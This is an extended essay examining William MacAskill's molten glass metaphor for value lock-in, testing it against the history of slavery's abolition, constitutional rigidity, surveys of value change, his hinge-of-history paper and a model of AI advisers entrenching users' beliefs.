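# MacAskill's molten glass metaphor and the lock-in of values

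## The molten glass passage and what it claims

William MacAskill is a Scottish moral philosopher and a founding figure of effective altruism, a movement and research field that looks for the best ways to help others. He was working at Oxford when he published *What We Owe the Future* in 2022. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation he co-founded, now describes him as a senior research fellow at Forethought, a nonprofit that studies the transition to a world with superintelligent AI. The book defends longtermism, the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*, a critical review by the philosopher Michael Plant (2023), starts by listing the three premises of MacAskill's case: future people count, there could be lots of them, and we can make their lives go better. MacAskill uses the molten glass metaphor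 to illustrate the last premise, picturing how people alive now could make a lasting difference.

### The wording

MacAskill first compares history to molten glass on page 6, in the introduction, as one of three metaphors that he uses throughout the book. He writes that society is "still malleable and can be blown into many shapes". Later it might cool and set, after which it would be "much harder to change". What happens while the glass is hot determines whether the finished piece is "beautiful or deformed", or whether it shatters.

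MacAskill hedges here, saying only that the glass *might* cool and that cold glass is *harder* to change. The glass could end up with a good lasting shape, a bad lasting shape, or no shape at all. The third ending most naturally stands for extinction or a collapse without recovery, so the passage covers more than values.

He returns to glassblowing in chapter 2 to describe a pattern he calls "early plasticity, later rigidity". There, cooled glass cannot change "without remelting". Chapter 4 applies the image to China. During the Hundred Schools of Thought, the period before 221 BC when Confucians, Legalists, Daoists and Mohists competed for influence, Chinese philosophical culture could still take one of many shapes. By the Song dynasty, more than a thousand years later, "the glass had cooled and set", and ideological change had become much more difficult, though still possible. MacAskill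 then calls the present the global equivalent of the Hundred Schools. The philosopher Eric Schliesser (2022), in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, quotes the chapter 4 passage along with the one from page 6, and disputes both.

The three versions differ in strength. Only in chapter 2 does MacAskill rule out further change, and even there he leaves the furnace available.

They also differ in whether the glass is history, society, or the philosophical culture of one country. Many readers shorten this to "values as molten glass". Giving What We Can's *Book review* compares the moral views that shape society to molten glass, and Prospect's *The philosophical necessity of long-term thinking* (2022) likewise explains the glassblowing as a contest between moral worldviews. The shorthand is loose but apt, because values are what MacAskill most fears will become fixed.

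### The teenager, the expedition and the ball

MacAskill uses three other metaphors, and each conveys something that the molten glass does not. The two main ones are humanity as an imprudent teenager and longtermism as an expedition into uncharted terrain. The third, in Chapter 1, is a ball rolling over a rugged landscape.

MacAskill also compares humanity to a teenager who has most of her life ahead of her and takes risks that could end it. He thinks the comparison understates his case, since a teenager knows roughly how long she can expect to live, while humanity might die young or last for an immense time. The teenager comparison brings in the length of the future, which the molten glass metaphor leaves out.

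MacAskill uses the expedition metaphor to admit ignorance. Explorers do not know what they will meet, but they can still prepare in ways that seem broadly useful. A glassblower, by contrast, usually knows what a good vase looks like before starting. Plant uses the expedition metaphor against MacAskill. He declines to join the expedition, comparing longtermism to a cheery Victorian explorer recruiting for a trip to El Dorado.

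The ball loses momentum and comes to rest in a valley or chasm, and a small push while it is moving can decide which one. MacAskill uses it to explain what he means by saying that society is out of equilibrium. The ball differs from the glass in two ways. The valleys exist before anyone pushes, so the number of resting places is limited, whereas a glassblower can make almost any shape. A ball at the bottom of a valley also rolls back when someone nudges it up the side, while cold glass resists or breaks. This second difference makes the ball a better model of a society whose institutions actively undo reforms.

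### Plasticity, rigidity and lock-in

A society, institution or set of values is plastic while it can still take many different forms, and becomes rigid once its form has settled and is hard to change. MacAskill gives the example of the United States Constitution. Its framers wrote it in 116 days, and Americans amended it eleven times in the first six years, but only once in the half-century before his book.

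Value lock-in is a much stronger notion than rigidity. It is an event after which the values guiding civilisation as a whole stay the same, or within a narrow range, for a very long time. Rigidity comes in degrees and can affect a single institution for a few decades. A constitution that is hard to amend is rigid, but that doesn't mean it will still be in force in a million years. The definition of lock-in covers good values as well as bad ones.

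To say how much a change matters over the long run, MacAskill multiplies three quantities. Significance is the average value that a state of affairs adds while it lasts. Persistence is how long it lasts once someone has brought it about. Contingency is the extent to which it would not have come about anyway, now or later. MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, give the exact version. Let T be the duration of the state of affairs, given the event that produced it. Let ΔT be the extra duration due to that event, and ΔV the extra value. Then:

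- significance = ΔV / ΔT
- persistence = T
- contingency = ΔT / T

Multiply the three and the durations cancel, leaving ΔV, the value that the event itself contributed.

Suppose a campaign wins a reform that adds 10 units of value a year for 1,000 years. The credit the campaign earns depends on what would have happened without it.

| Without the campaign, the reform would have come | Extra years due to the campaign | Contingency | Credit (10 × 1,000 × contingency) |
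|---|---|---|---|
| never | 1,000 | 1 | 10,000 units |
| 100 years later | 100 | 0.1 | 1,000 units |
| never or 100 years later, with equal probability | 550 (expected) | 0.55 | 5,500 units |

The reform is equally good and durable in every row. In the middle row, the campaign gets only a tenth of the credit because somebody else would have won the same reform a century later. That calculation assumes that the early and late reforms end on the same date. If the late one also lasted 1,000 years, the total duration would be the same with or without the campaign, so contingency would be zero and the campaign would only have moved the same 10,000 units a century earlier.

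When a feature's value varies over time, significance has to be averaged over only the periods that the event adds. MacAskill and colleagues give the example of a feature of the world that contributes 1, 2, 4 and 8 units in four successive periods. Without a certain event, it would be present only in the middle two, so the event adds the first and the last. Persistence is then 4, contingency is one half, and significance is 4.5, the average over the two added periods, rather than 3.75, the average over all four. The product is 9, which equals the value contributed in the added periods (1 + 8).

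The definitions work poorly when an event improves a state of affairs without prolonging it, because ΔT is then zero and significance is undefined. For such cases they sketch an alternative in which contingency is the share of the total *value* due to the event. The two versions agree whenever the feature contributes a constant amount of value per year and the event does not change that amount.

The formula shows why MacAskill wants plasticity first and rigidity second. While a society is soft, small acts can settle which form it takes, so contingency can be high. But if it stays soft, the next generation can undo those effects, so persistence is low. Once a society is rigid, its form will last, but newcomers can change little. People who act shortly before a society hardens therefore have the most influence.

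### How far a society resembles glass

Molten glass hardens as it cools without anyone intending it, but it is doubtful that societies do the same. The economist Robin Hanson (2022), in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, argues that MacAskill conflates two quite different processes. In one, a single immortal power with stable values takes over the world and prevents any deviation. In the other, values compete in a stable environment until the fittest become the most common. Only competition resembles cooling, since no one needs to plan the result, whereas people or machines must carry out a takeover.

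Schliesser observes that most of MacAskill's examples of long-lasting lock-in are effects of conquest, which suggests that deliberate action is often the cause. He adds that the Hundred Schools flourished during the Warring States period, when no empire ruled China, and concludes that anyone who values plasticity should study the institutions that keep empires from forming. If that is right, whether the glass stays molten depends partly on political choices. Hanson points out that firms, cities and nations can outlive all their members and yet often change their values, which is hard to reconcile with any general tendency for values to set.

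A society also hardens unevenly. MacAskill notes that Massachusetts became the first American state to legalise same-sex marriage in 2004 and that the Supreme Court extended it to the whole country eleven years later. The Court relied on the Fourteenth Amendment, whose accepted meaning had changed greatly since 1868 even though its wording had not.

A glass vase normally has one maker, who stands outside it, but MacAskill writes only that society "can be blown" and doesn't say by whom. In practice, the people who shape society are part of it, and there are billions of them who want different things. Schliesser complains that MacAskill and his movement have in effect appointed themselves humanity's legislators without anyone's consent. Wolfendale, in *The Weight of Forever*, objects to the artisan's outlook itself. He argues that the same ethical demands may apply to each person without requiring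 everyone to act as one agent, and that some futures can be worse than others without any being the best, just as there is no best painting.

This counts against "beautiful or deformed" as a simple scale. It weakens MacAskill's practical advice less, because he does not propose a finished shape. According to Giving What We Can, he concludes that we ought to build "a morally exploratory world".

A glassblower wants to finish the piece, so the metaphor doesn't fit the lesson Stein takes from it in *What We Owe to the Future, William MacAskill*, which is that we should keep the glass fluid for later generations. Wolfendale instead reads MacAskill as wanting to delay the glass setting until humanity has worked out which values to lock in. MacAskill's text partly supports this reading, since he recommends centuries of reflection before irreversible steps such as locking in values. He also accepts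 that keeping options open would itself require locking in some institutions, which he calls the lock-in paradox. Hanson thinks this understates the danger, because a central power strong enough to hold back competition between values could itself lock them in.

Cold glass can be melted again, and so far societies whose values had set have also become malleable again. The explainer *what is value lock in* recounts how the Qin, under Legalist influence, conquered China in 221 BC and took strong measures against every rival school, but fell fifteen years later. Confucianism then became the favoured ideology of dynasty after dynasty for some two thousand years, until 1912. The communist government suppressed it after 1949, and it is now reviving.

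That persistence is impressive but falls far short of permanence. To get from "very hard to change" to value lock-in, MacAskill needs a reason to think that some future hardening will be irreversible, and he finds it in advanced AI. The image of shattered glass has the opposite problem, because it makes the damage look reversible. A glassmaker can melt the shards and start again, and MacAskill thinks civilisation would probably recover from most collapses, but nobody can reverse extinction.

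### Three claims in one image

The molten glass metaphor combines three claims that can be true or false independently. One is that a society's values could have turned out differently. Values could be malleable without this being true, just as soft glass blown into a mould comes out the same every time. If economic pressure or moral reasoning pushes every society towards the same values, reformers change when those values arrive and little else, as in the middle row of the table. Plant suspects that this is the usual case, and that rights movements are contingent only in their timing, by a matter of decades.

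MacAskill also claims that the glass is still soft. It might instead have set already, after millennia of being soft, perhaps with the spread of a single global culture. His remaining claim is that the glass will set. If it never does, people today can shape society, but so can everyone after them, and the present has no special importance.

MacAskill needs all three claims to conclude that people alive today have a rare chance to influence the very long run. The claim that the glass will set is a forecast, and the claim that it is soft today is a judgement about a process still under way. Only the claim that the shape could have been different is about past events, which historians can examine. MacAskill's longest example of this is the abolition of slavery.

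## Could moral history have gone otherwise? The case of slavery

People have kept slaves for as long as there have been written records, and for most of that time they considered slavery normal. Today it is illegal in every country. In chapter 3 of *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill asks whether that reversal had to happen. Abolition may have been like electricity, which any society would have adopted once somebody had the idea, or like the necktie, which spread around the world but could easily have been something else.

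### MacAskill's argument

Enslaved people had always resisted, so resistance alone cannot explain why a campaign against slavery first succeeded in early nineteenth-century Britain. MacAskill attributes this success partly to a small group of Quakers, especially Benjamin Lay, a man with dwarfism who had seen slavery in Barbados before settling in Pennsylvania. *Celebrating Benjamin Lay (died on this day 265 years ago)* includes MacAskill's description of Lay haranguing the Philadelphia Quakers about slavery for twenty-seven years.

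MacAskill's main source is the Columbia University historian Christopher Leslie Brown, who wrote *Moral Capital* (2006). In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, an interview with the magazine Asterisk, Brown explains that Quakers gave dissenters more room than other churches did. Many Quakers owned slaves, but purists among them made giving up slaves a test of being a true Quaker. They took the cause to outsiders only around the time of the American Revolution.

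In 1787 campaigners in London founded a society to abolish the slave trade. Brown considers Thomas Clarkson, then in his twenties, its most important organiser. The historian Wyman-McCarthy recounts in *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future* how petitions soon flooded Parliament and people of every class boycotted slave-grown sugar. Parliament banned the British slave trade in 1807 and voted in 1833 to end slavery in most of the empire. Britain then used treaties, bribes and the Royal Navy to make other countries give up the trade.

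MacAskill stresses how lucky the campaigners were. If the American colonies had stayed in the empire, the planters' lobby would have been larger. Reforms in 1829 and 1832 produced a largely abolitionist Parliament, and a slave rebellion in Jamaica in 1831–32 helped convince its members that slavery endangered the colonies. Two leading campaigners, William Wilberforce and Zachary Macaulay, died between 1833 and 1838, so a delay of a few years might have stalled the cause. In 1824 another leader, Fowell Buxton, would reportedly have been satisfied with abolition within seventy years.

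MacAskill concludes that, if history had gone differently, the modern world "could be one with widespread, legally permitted slavery". He claims only that this was possible and does not estimate its probability. He rejects outright only the view that economics made abolition inevitable. He sees merit both in the view that the rise of liberal thought made abolition very likely and in the view that it depended on one campaign.

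MacAskill comes closest to a stronger claim when he writes that without the antislavery campaign slavery "might well have persisted even to this day". He presents this as something a reader might think, then attributes the view to Brown. As evidence he quotes *Moral Capital*, where Brown calls the British antislavery movement "a contingent event that just as easily might never have occurred". But in that sentence Brown doesn't say how long slavery would have lasted without the movement.

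### What Brown thinks was unlikely

Brown's remarks in two interviews seem to conflict. He told 80,000 Hours that the changes of the nineteenth century were "actually very unlikely" given where the world had been in the eighteenth. He told Asterisk that today's consensus against slavery was not inevitable, but that he was not calling it "unlikely or highly contingent".

Most of the conflict between Brown's two remarks disappears if the step he finds improbable is the birth of an antislavery movement, as he said in the 80,000 Hours interview. Before the last quarter of the eighteenth century, no political elite in Western Europe or the Americas was debating the future of slavery. Once a movement existed and every generation took up the argument again, a law against slavery or the slave trade became far more likely. Abolition could therefore have been unlikely in 1750 but likely by 1800. The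 Asterisk remark is still the milder of the two, and quoting only the other makes Brown sound surer than he is. He told both interviewers that nobody can know what would have happened.

Brown thinks that people in any slave society could see that slavery was wrong but found ways to live with it, much as many people now do with eating meat. The change came during the American Revolution, when opposing slavery became politically useful. American patriots blamed British slave merchants for slavery, while the British blamed American planters. These accusations broke what Brown calls a conspiracy of silence. He doubts that abolition would have become a political issue in the same way without the Revolution, although he thinks Massachusetts might have outlawed slaveholding on its own. He also thinks that if Clarkson had died of smallpox at the age of six, Britain might still have had an antislavery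 movement, but a different one.

Wyman-McCarthy observes that Brown emphasises the contingency of the moment and MacAskill the contingency of the activists' choices. In the metaphor, Brown explains why the glass was hot, while MacAskill is more interested in who was blowing it. The difference affects what reformers today can learn from abolition. If a rare political crisis made it possible, equally determined people at other times would have failed. Lay, for example, died in 1759, nearly three decades before the London campaign began.

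### A century late, or never?

Brown told 80,000 Hours that without abolitionists slavery could have lasted into the early twentieth century, and he told Asterisk "well into the 20th century". 80,000 Hours went further in its summary of the episode, suggesting that widespread slavery in 2023 is not so far-fetched. Brown's dates are less surprising given that slavery did last that long in some countries. Ethiopia abolished it in 1942, Saudi Arabia and Yemen in 1962, and Mauritania in 1980.

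Chance can affect when a reform comes or whether it comes at all, and nearly all the evidence so far is about timing. Timing matters enormously, since an extra century of slavery would have ruined millions of lives. But MacAskill wants to show that people can change the very long run, and by his own measure of contingency, campaigners who bring a lasting reform forward by a century get credit only for that century.

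A delay becomes permanent only if the chance of abolition stays extremely low. Suppose, for illustration, that a slave-owning world has the same chance of producing a successful abolition movement in every century.

| Chance per century | Average wait | Chance that slavery lasts 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 200 years | practically zero |
| 10% | 1,000 years | about 1 in 38,000 |
| 2% | 5,000 years | about 13% |

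The bottom row fits a crude reading of history, with one successful movement in roughly 5,000 years of written records. It gives some support to MacAskill's suggestion that abolition might be contingent on a scale of "centuries or even millennia". However, the reading holds only if newspapers, mass literacy and elected parliaments did nothing to improve the odds, which is hard to believe. Even at 2 per cent, slavery probably ends within 10,000 years, a short time compared with the futures MacAskill has in mind. For slavery to last indefinitely, something would have to keep the chance near zero, and nineteenth-century slaveholders had no technology to do this.

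MacAskill's best evidence for a long delay in abolition is that liberal societies have tolerated other kinds of forced labour. The United States conscripted almost two million men to fight in Vietnam. At Parchman Farm, a Mississippi prison, guards made prisoners pick cotton under threat of the whip, and the worst practices ended only in the 1970s. The constitutional amendment that abolished American slavery still allows involuntary servitude as a punishment for crime. These cases show that a society can believe in liberty and tolerate a glaring exception for generations. They are weaker evidence that it could do so forever, since the courts eventually acted against Parchman.

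### Was slavery doomed anyway?

Some historians have looked for the cause of abolition in economics. Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that profits from slavery helped to finance the Industrial Revolution. He thought industrial Britain then discarded slavery when the West Indian plantations were in decline. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the plantations were thriving when Parliament acted.

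MacAskill sides with Drescher and lists what abolition cost Britain. The government paid slave owners £20 million, or 40 per cent of the Treasury's annual spending. The price of sugar rose by about half. From 1807 to 1867, suppressing the slave trade cost almost 2 per cent of national income a year. The trade was not declining on its own either, since slavers took more Africans across the Atlantic in the 1820s than in any other decade except the 1780s.

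Brown agrees with the main point. He told 80,000 Hours that he knows of no slaveholders in the Americas who gave up slavery because it had stopped being profitable. But he is more cautious than MacAskill about Williams. He says that most specialists reject the "crudest version" of the thesis, and that the links between abolition and industrialisation need to be re-examined. Wyman-McCarthy reports that research in the 1970s disproved the claim about falling profits, while Williams's other explanation, the rise of free-market ideology after American independence, lasted longer.

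*What We Owe the Past*, an essay in the journal Logos, makes the harshest criticism of MacAskill's history. It accuses him of making a straw man of Williams and dismissing him out of hand in order to deny any link between capitalism and slavery. This is partly unfair. MacAskill gives several paragraphs of evidence against the economic explanation of abolition, much of it showing how profitable slavery was. But he ignores Williams's other claim, that slavery helped to build industrial capitalism.

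The Logos essay also accuses MacAskill of misusing two historians. He cites Robin Blackburn against Williams, although Blackburn describes his own findings as consistent with a strong version of the Williams thesis. The citation is embarrassing if Blackburn meant Williams's account of abolition, but much less so if he meant Williams's account of industrialisation. MacAskill also takes Lay's story from Marcus Rediker's biography but leaves out Rediker's argument that Lay opposed slavery as part of a wider revolt against the values of the marketplace. The omission misrepresents Lay's motives but does little to weaken the argument that abolition was contingent, because a radical critic of commerce was at least as unusual in the 1730s as a single-issue campaigner.

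Schliesser's more relevant objection, in *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)* (2022), is that MacAskill prefers "moral entrepreneurs" to revolution, war and politics, and never mentions Toussaint Louverture, who led the Haitian Revolution, or Abraham Lincoln. MacAskill says he concentrates on what is hard to explain, and resistance by enslaved people is not hard to explain. But if he wants to know what would have happened without the Quakers, he has to consider the other ways slavery could have ended. The rebels who rose in Haiti in 1791 destroyed slavery in the richest slave colony in the Americas, which shows that slavery could fall without the consent of those who profited from it. Brown considers that revolution a product of exceptional circumstances, however, so it does not prove that other revolutions would have followed.

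Economic change might also have helped end slavery indirectly, through politics. Brown told 80,000 Hours that many abolitionists were rich enough to take part in politics but not rich enough to own slaves, and that they resented slaveholders' power. He would start there if he had to argue that economic development doomed slavery, though he finds that argument too crude. The argument is still awkward for MacAskill, who counts the parliamentary reform of 1832 as a stroke of luck, because many countries widened the vote over the following century.

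Both men doubt that machines would have made slaves unnecessary. Mechanical harvesting became widespread in the American South only after the Second World War, and owners have also used slaves as servants, soldiers and officials, and for sex. Mechanisation could therefore have greatly reduced plantation slavery without ending slavery.

### Wealth, education and the shortage of independent cases

Many readers of MacAskill's book thought instead that prosperity would have turned people against slavery sooner or later. Surveys find that as countries grow richer and better educated, their people tend to care more about self-expression and less about tradition and survival. When 80,000 Hours asked Brown whether he placed any stock in this argument, he replied, "Not at all." He said that the wealthiest nations of eighteenth-century Europe were deeply committed to slavery, as Rome had been, and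 that the rich European powers of the late nineteenth century used their wealth to subjugate much of Africa and Asia.

His examples refute a universal law, but there could still be a tendency. Rome was rich but had no mass schooling or industrial middle class. Brown also had not seen the survey research before the interview, so his judgment of it carries less weight than his account of the eighteenth century.

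In *Worldwide divergence of values*, Jackson and Medvedev (2024) offer a more direct test by comparing the answers that 406,185 people in 76 countries gave to 40 questions about values between 1981 and 2022. National averages moved further apart on 27 of the questions. For example, when surveyors first asked, 39 per cent of Australians and 32 per cent of Pakistanis named obedience as an important quality in children. In the latest surveys, 18 per cent of Australians and 49 per cent of Pakistanis did.

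Countries with similar incomes tended to hold similar values, so wealth may well matter. But neighbouring countries also became more alike while the world as a whole diverged, which a simple trend towards shared modern values cannot explain. MacAskill (2025) mentions the study in a footnote to *Better Futures*, warning that he and his co-author have not vetted it and that values are difficult to measure over time. The largest divergences concern sex, family and the ending of life, and countries could disagree about all of these while agreeing about slavery.

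That agreement would be strong evidence of convergence, in which different societies arrive at the same values from different starting points, if each country had reached it independently. But Brown told Asterisk that no country abolished slavery without the example or force of the British Empire, and that Portugal, France and the Netherlands ended their slave trades under British pressure. Haiti is an obvious exception to the first claim. France abolished slavery in 1794, but Napoleon reversed the decision eight years later, and the founder of the French abolitionist society had been inspired by a meeting with Clarkson in London.

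Societies that have influenced one another cannot count as separate pieces of evidence, a difficulty that researchers who compare cultures call Galton's problem. A hundred countries that followed Britain's example in abolishing slavery amount to little more than one observation. Such a record cannot establish whether abolition was inevitable or a fluke.

A few older comparisons are more independent, and they support MacAskill's view. After the fourteenth-century Black Death, free labour replaced serfdom in Western Europe, while serfdom intensified in parts of Eastern Europe. In China, several rulers tried to reform or abolish slavery, but it kept returning under new dynasties until its final abolition in 1909. Neither history shows a steady trend towards freedom. But both took place mostly before industrialisation, so we cannot tell from them what modern societies would have done.

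### Would reflection lead everyone to the same values?

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse, argues that even under reasonably good conditions, most people with power would be unlikely to come to hold the correct moral view and want to act on it. They are responding to the view that societies will agree in the end because moral arguments are the same for everyone, and people who think for long enough correct mistakes such as slavery. Someone could hold that view and still accept all this history.

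Moorhouse and MacAskill give little weight to today's moral agreement. People with very different ideals all want health and wealth, since these are useful for almost any purpose, but they may disagree once both are plentiful. Someone who values only pleasure might then choose a state of undifferentiated bliss that someone who values satisfied desires would find nearly worthless. People also conform to the powerful. In 1890 the president of the Mormon Church, under intense pressure from the American government, announced a revelation against polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Moorhouse and MacAskill see abolition under British pressure as another example of this conformity. Nobody has yet reflected for very long, either, and views that are close now may diverge with more reflection, just as two people who set out from the same spot in slightly different directions are close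 together after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles.

They find past moral progress no more reassuring. People raised with modern values will naturally think history has been moving in the right direction. The trend towards liberal values may be a single wave that might never have happened, a by-product of industrial economies, or a result of countries conforming for the sake of trade and peace. None of these explanations gives a reason to expect further progress.

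Their main argument does not depend on history. If there are objective moral truths, the correct view may seem alien to most people, who might prefer not to learn it or might learn it without acting on it. If there are no such truths, people who start with different intuitions and reflect in different ways have little reason to reach the same conclusions. Even two convinced utilitarians could disagree about which experiences are best.

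This is a good reply to anyone who expects complete agreement. Moorhouse and MacAskill assume that the best futures are a narrow target, so that even small disagreements lose most of the value. But banning slavery takes only rough agreement, and moral outlooks that differ on almost everything else can support it. Most societies might therefore have eventually abolished slavery without ever agreeing on an ideal future. In that case abolition is a poor example of something that might never have happened, though MacAskill could still be right about other values.

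Moorhouse and MacAskill also don't think that a good future requires everyone to agree. In his 2022 book, MacAskill put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1 per cent of what it could be, and he now puts it at 5 to 10 per cent. He and Moorhouse think the most promising route is trade between groups with different values. For instance, people with conventional values might keep the Milky Way while a utilitarian minority settled other galaxies. Such bargains are possible only while groups with different values still hold some power, and Forethought lists the concentration of power among the main obstacles.

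## Are society's values still open to change?

The abolition of slavery shows at most that values were malleable in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, and they may have hardened since. MacAskill thinks they have not, and he gives three reasons in chapter 1 of *What We Owe the Future*: the world is changing unusually fast and cannot keep changing this fast, humanity is unusually connected, and society has not yet settled into a stable state.

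### Growth, connection and rest

For the first 290,000 years of human existence the world economy hardly grew. It grew by about 0.1 per cent a year in the agricultural era and has grown by about 3 per cent a year in recent decades, with the latest doubling taking nineteen years. MacAskill argues that such fast growth cannot last. At just 2 per cent a year, output after 10,000 years would be about 10⁸⁶ times what it is now (1.02¹⁰⁰⁰⁰). Fewer than 10⁶⁷ atoms lie within 10,000 light years of Earth, the furthest anyone could travel in that time. Each atom would have to produce about 10¹⁹ times as much as the whole world economy does today.

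Schliesser sees no reason why value added per atom could not keep rising. He has a point, since people will pay more for a better song or medicine that contains no extra matter. But it is hard to imagine what people would be buying if growth continued at 2 per cent a year. After about 7,800 years, output per atom would equal that of today's entire world economy, and output would keep growing tenfold every 116 years.

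The calculation is sound enough, but little follows from it. Growth must slow within ten thousand years, but MacAskill accepts that it could continue for several thousand, and someone living in the year 5000 might be able to make the same argument. The calculation also concerns economic output, not values. MacAskill connects the two only briefly, when he adds "arguably moral change" to a list of things now happening unusually fast by historical standards.

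MacAskill argues that the world is now connected enough for ideas to reach everyone. Two thousand years ago the Roman Empire and Han China each held up to 30 per cent of the world's population, yet they barely knew of each other. If people settle other stars, distance will divide them again, since exchanging a message and reply with even the nearest star would take almost nine years. In the meantime, a small group can influence the whole of civilisation.

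This shows how far an idea can travel, but not whether the people who hear it will change their minds. Governments, companies and rival movements have the same reach, and many have far more money. Connection can also spread one outlook so widely that few alternatives survive. Schliesser notes that MacAskill writes of modern "homogeneity" and a "single global culture", which is in tension with his view that the glass is soft.

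Only the claim that society has not settled is directly about malleability. MacAskill infers it from how recent the great economic and technological changes are, which suggests that society, like the rolling ball, has not had time to come to rest. That is reasonable for the economy, but the claim about values needs separate evidence, and Schliesser complains that MacAskill never offers a measure of plasticity. The surveys that Jackson and Medvedev analysed provide some evidence that national values are still changing. But this doesn't show that anyone can direct the change, because values could shift every decade for reasons that no campaigner can influence.

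### Early plasticity, later rigidity

MacAskill also relies on the claim that early plasticity gives way to rigidity. Schliesser counts this among the book's contentious claims, along with the claims that society is plastic now and that people can shape its future values.

The division of Korea fits the pattern well. In August 1945 two American officers with a *National Geographic* map took about half an hour to choose the 38th parallel as the boundary between the Soviet and American occupation zones. They could easily have drawn a different line. The war that broke out five years later killed millions of people but left the border close to where it had started, and the border has hardly moved since 1953. However, armies and great powers hold it in place. Korea shows that a hasty decision can last when somebody defends it, but it doesn't show that values harden by themselves.

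MacAskill's example of the United States Constitution is less convincing. Change did become rare after the early burst of amendments. The only amendment of the last fifty years, ratified in 1992, deals with congressional pay and was first proposed in 1789. Harvard Gazette's *Constitution was made to be amended. So what's stopping us?* (2026) puts the last meaningful amendment in 1971. *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?* reports that reformers have proposed thousands more in the past half-century and that all have failed.

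But Americans have gone even longer without amending the Constitution than they have since 1971. They ratified no amendments between 1804 and 1865. Then, in the five years after the Civil War, they ratified three, which abolished slavery, defined citizenship to include black people and barred racial restrictions on voting. UnHerd (2023) describes these amendments as recasting the relationship between the national government and its citizens. Another 43 years passed without an amendment, followed by four between 1913 and 1920. The full record alternates between long gaps and bursts of amendments, rather than moving from early plasticity to later rigidity.

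MacAskill quotes President John Adams, who predicted that America's institutions "will not wholly wear out for thousands of years" and that if they set out wrong, only accident could return them to the right path. They did set out wrong, because the Constitution protected slavery. Americans corrected this within eighty years, though only after a war that killed more than 600,000 people. MacAskill can describe this as remelting the glass. But if rigid institutions soften again every few generations, the early period is not the only chance to change them, just as an American reformer had far more influence over the Constitution in 1866 than in 1820.

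Amendments may also be a poor measure of rigidity. *Dispatches From Amendment Valley* argues that national constitutional change continued throughout the six decades before the Civil War. If so, the Constitution was less rigid than its unchanged text suggests, and the same may be true today.

China's Hundred Schools of Thought is MacAskill's closest example to values, and he compares it to the present because "no single worldview has yet won out". Schliesser asks what produces such periods. He finds a similar mixture of war, political division and intellectual fertility in Renaissance Italy and perhaps in ancient India, but he doesn't think diversity requires war. Max Weber attributed it to the division of labour, while Plato and the medieval philosopher al-Farabi attributed it to the varied passions that flourish in democracies. If Weber was right, a modern economy keeps producing new outlooks,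 and the diversity need not end over time. Schliesser adds that writing, which MacAskill credits with preserving ideas for thousands of years, also greatly increased the number of ideas in circulation.

*What We Owe the Past* raises the opposite possibility, that one outlook has already won. It asks why MacAskill regards today's values as malleable when this is arguably a time of "extraordinary ideological hegemony". It points out that the word "capitalism" appears in his book only in the title of Eric Williams's study of slavery. The essay doesn't try to measure this hegemony, and the surveys are evidence against it for values in general. The claim is more plausible for economic ideas among the powerful. Even then, a dominant view need not be rigid. Almost every European government accepted slavery in 1750, and that consensus turned out to be fragile.

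### MacAskill's earlier doubts

Two years before his book appeared, MacAskill argued against a claim that sounds much like his own in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020). The philosopher Derek Parfit had written that "we live during the hinge of history", which MacAskill interprets as the claim that we are among the very most influential people who will ever live. He defines a time's influence as how much expected good one can do by spending a unit of resources then, instead of investing it for later.

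MacAskill's first objection is statistical. Suppose a trillion trillion people are still to come. Before we look at any evidence, our chance of being among the million most influential is one in a million trillion, roughly the chance of dealing three royal flushes in a row. With only a hundred trillion people to come, the chance is still one in a hundred million. Raising that to one in ten would take evidence that multiplies the odds by about ten million. A randomised trial that just reaches statistical significance multiplies them by about three, and he saw no reason to give informal arguments about the future much more weight than that. He thought that people who seem to be living at the hinge of history are more likely to have made a mistake than to be living at it.

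As a warning, he quotes Li Si, who urged the ruler of Qin to conquer the rival Chinese states because "This is the one moment in 10,000 ages". Plant has the same worry about MacAskill's book, and asks whether people always think their time is special. But Li Si is an awkward example for sceptics, because the conquest he recommended did end the Warring States period, and emperors ruled China for most of the next two thousand years.

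MacAskill also argued that influence has grown with knowledge. A well-educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms and knew nothing of most threats to human survival. Such a person would have done more good by passing money on to us, and we may be in the same position relative to our descendants. In *The Hinge of History Hypothesis*, Mogensen (2022) criticises both arguments and finds the definition of influence ambiguous.

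The book does not entirely contradict the paper. In the paper, MacAskill accepted that rapid growth and life on a single planet make our time unusual, and that the most influential people may well live within the next few thousand years. He doubted only that they are alive now. In the book he writes that "few people who ever live" will have as much power to improve the future as we do. At today's birth rates, more than a trillion people will be born in the next ten thousand years, but even they would be "few" if a trillion trillion people ever live.

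That reading makes the two works consistent, but it removes the urgency. If the whole period is equally influential, most of the people who can shape the future have not been born, and we could leave much of the work to them. MacAskill needs a reason to expect the glass to set soon, so his case for urgency depends heavily on AI.

Influence in the paper's sense also differs from plasticity. A hunter-gatherer might have been able to redirect all of later history without any way of knowing it. MacAskill would call that time pivotal but not influential. Values today could likewise be open to change while nobody knows which way to change them.

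### Is AI already narrowing people's views?

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from what people write and influence what people think. Developers then train later versions on what those people write. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose that this loop entrenches existing beliefs and makes them less diverse.

In one mathematical model, a group of users and one AI adviser try to estimate an unknown number. Each user takes noisy measurements and consults the adviser, which forms its estimate by combining everyone's beliefs. The users treat its answer as independent evidence, although it partly repeats what they told it. They therefore count their own opinions twice, become more confident, and pass that confidence back to the adviser.

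Let λ₁ be the weight that the adviser gives each user, λ₂ the weight that each user gives the adviser, and N − 1 the number of users. Each trip round the loop multiplies the echo by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. If this product is 1 or less, everyone's beliefs converge on the truth. If it is greater than 1, the echo outgrows the new measurements and the group becomes ever more certain of a false answer. With 100 users, this happens if both weights are above 0.1.

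The result assumes that users never talk to one another and never notice that the AI is echoing their beliefs. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to trust each voice less as a group gets larger, so a billion users would not guarantee a runaway feedback loop. They also leave open how fact-checking, or knowledge that AI gains independently of people, would affect the loop. The model also concerns a question with a correct answer, which many disputes about values may not have.

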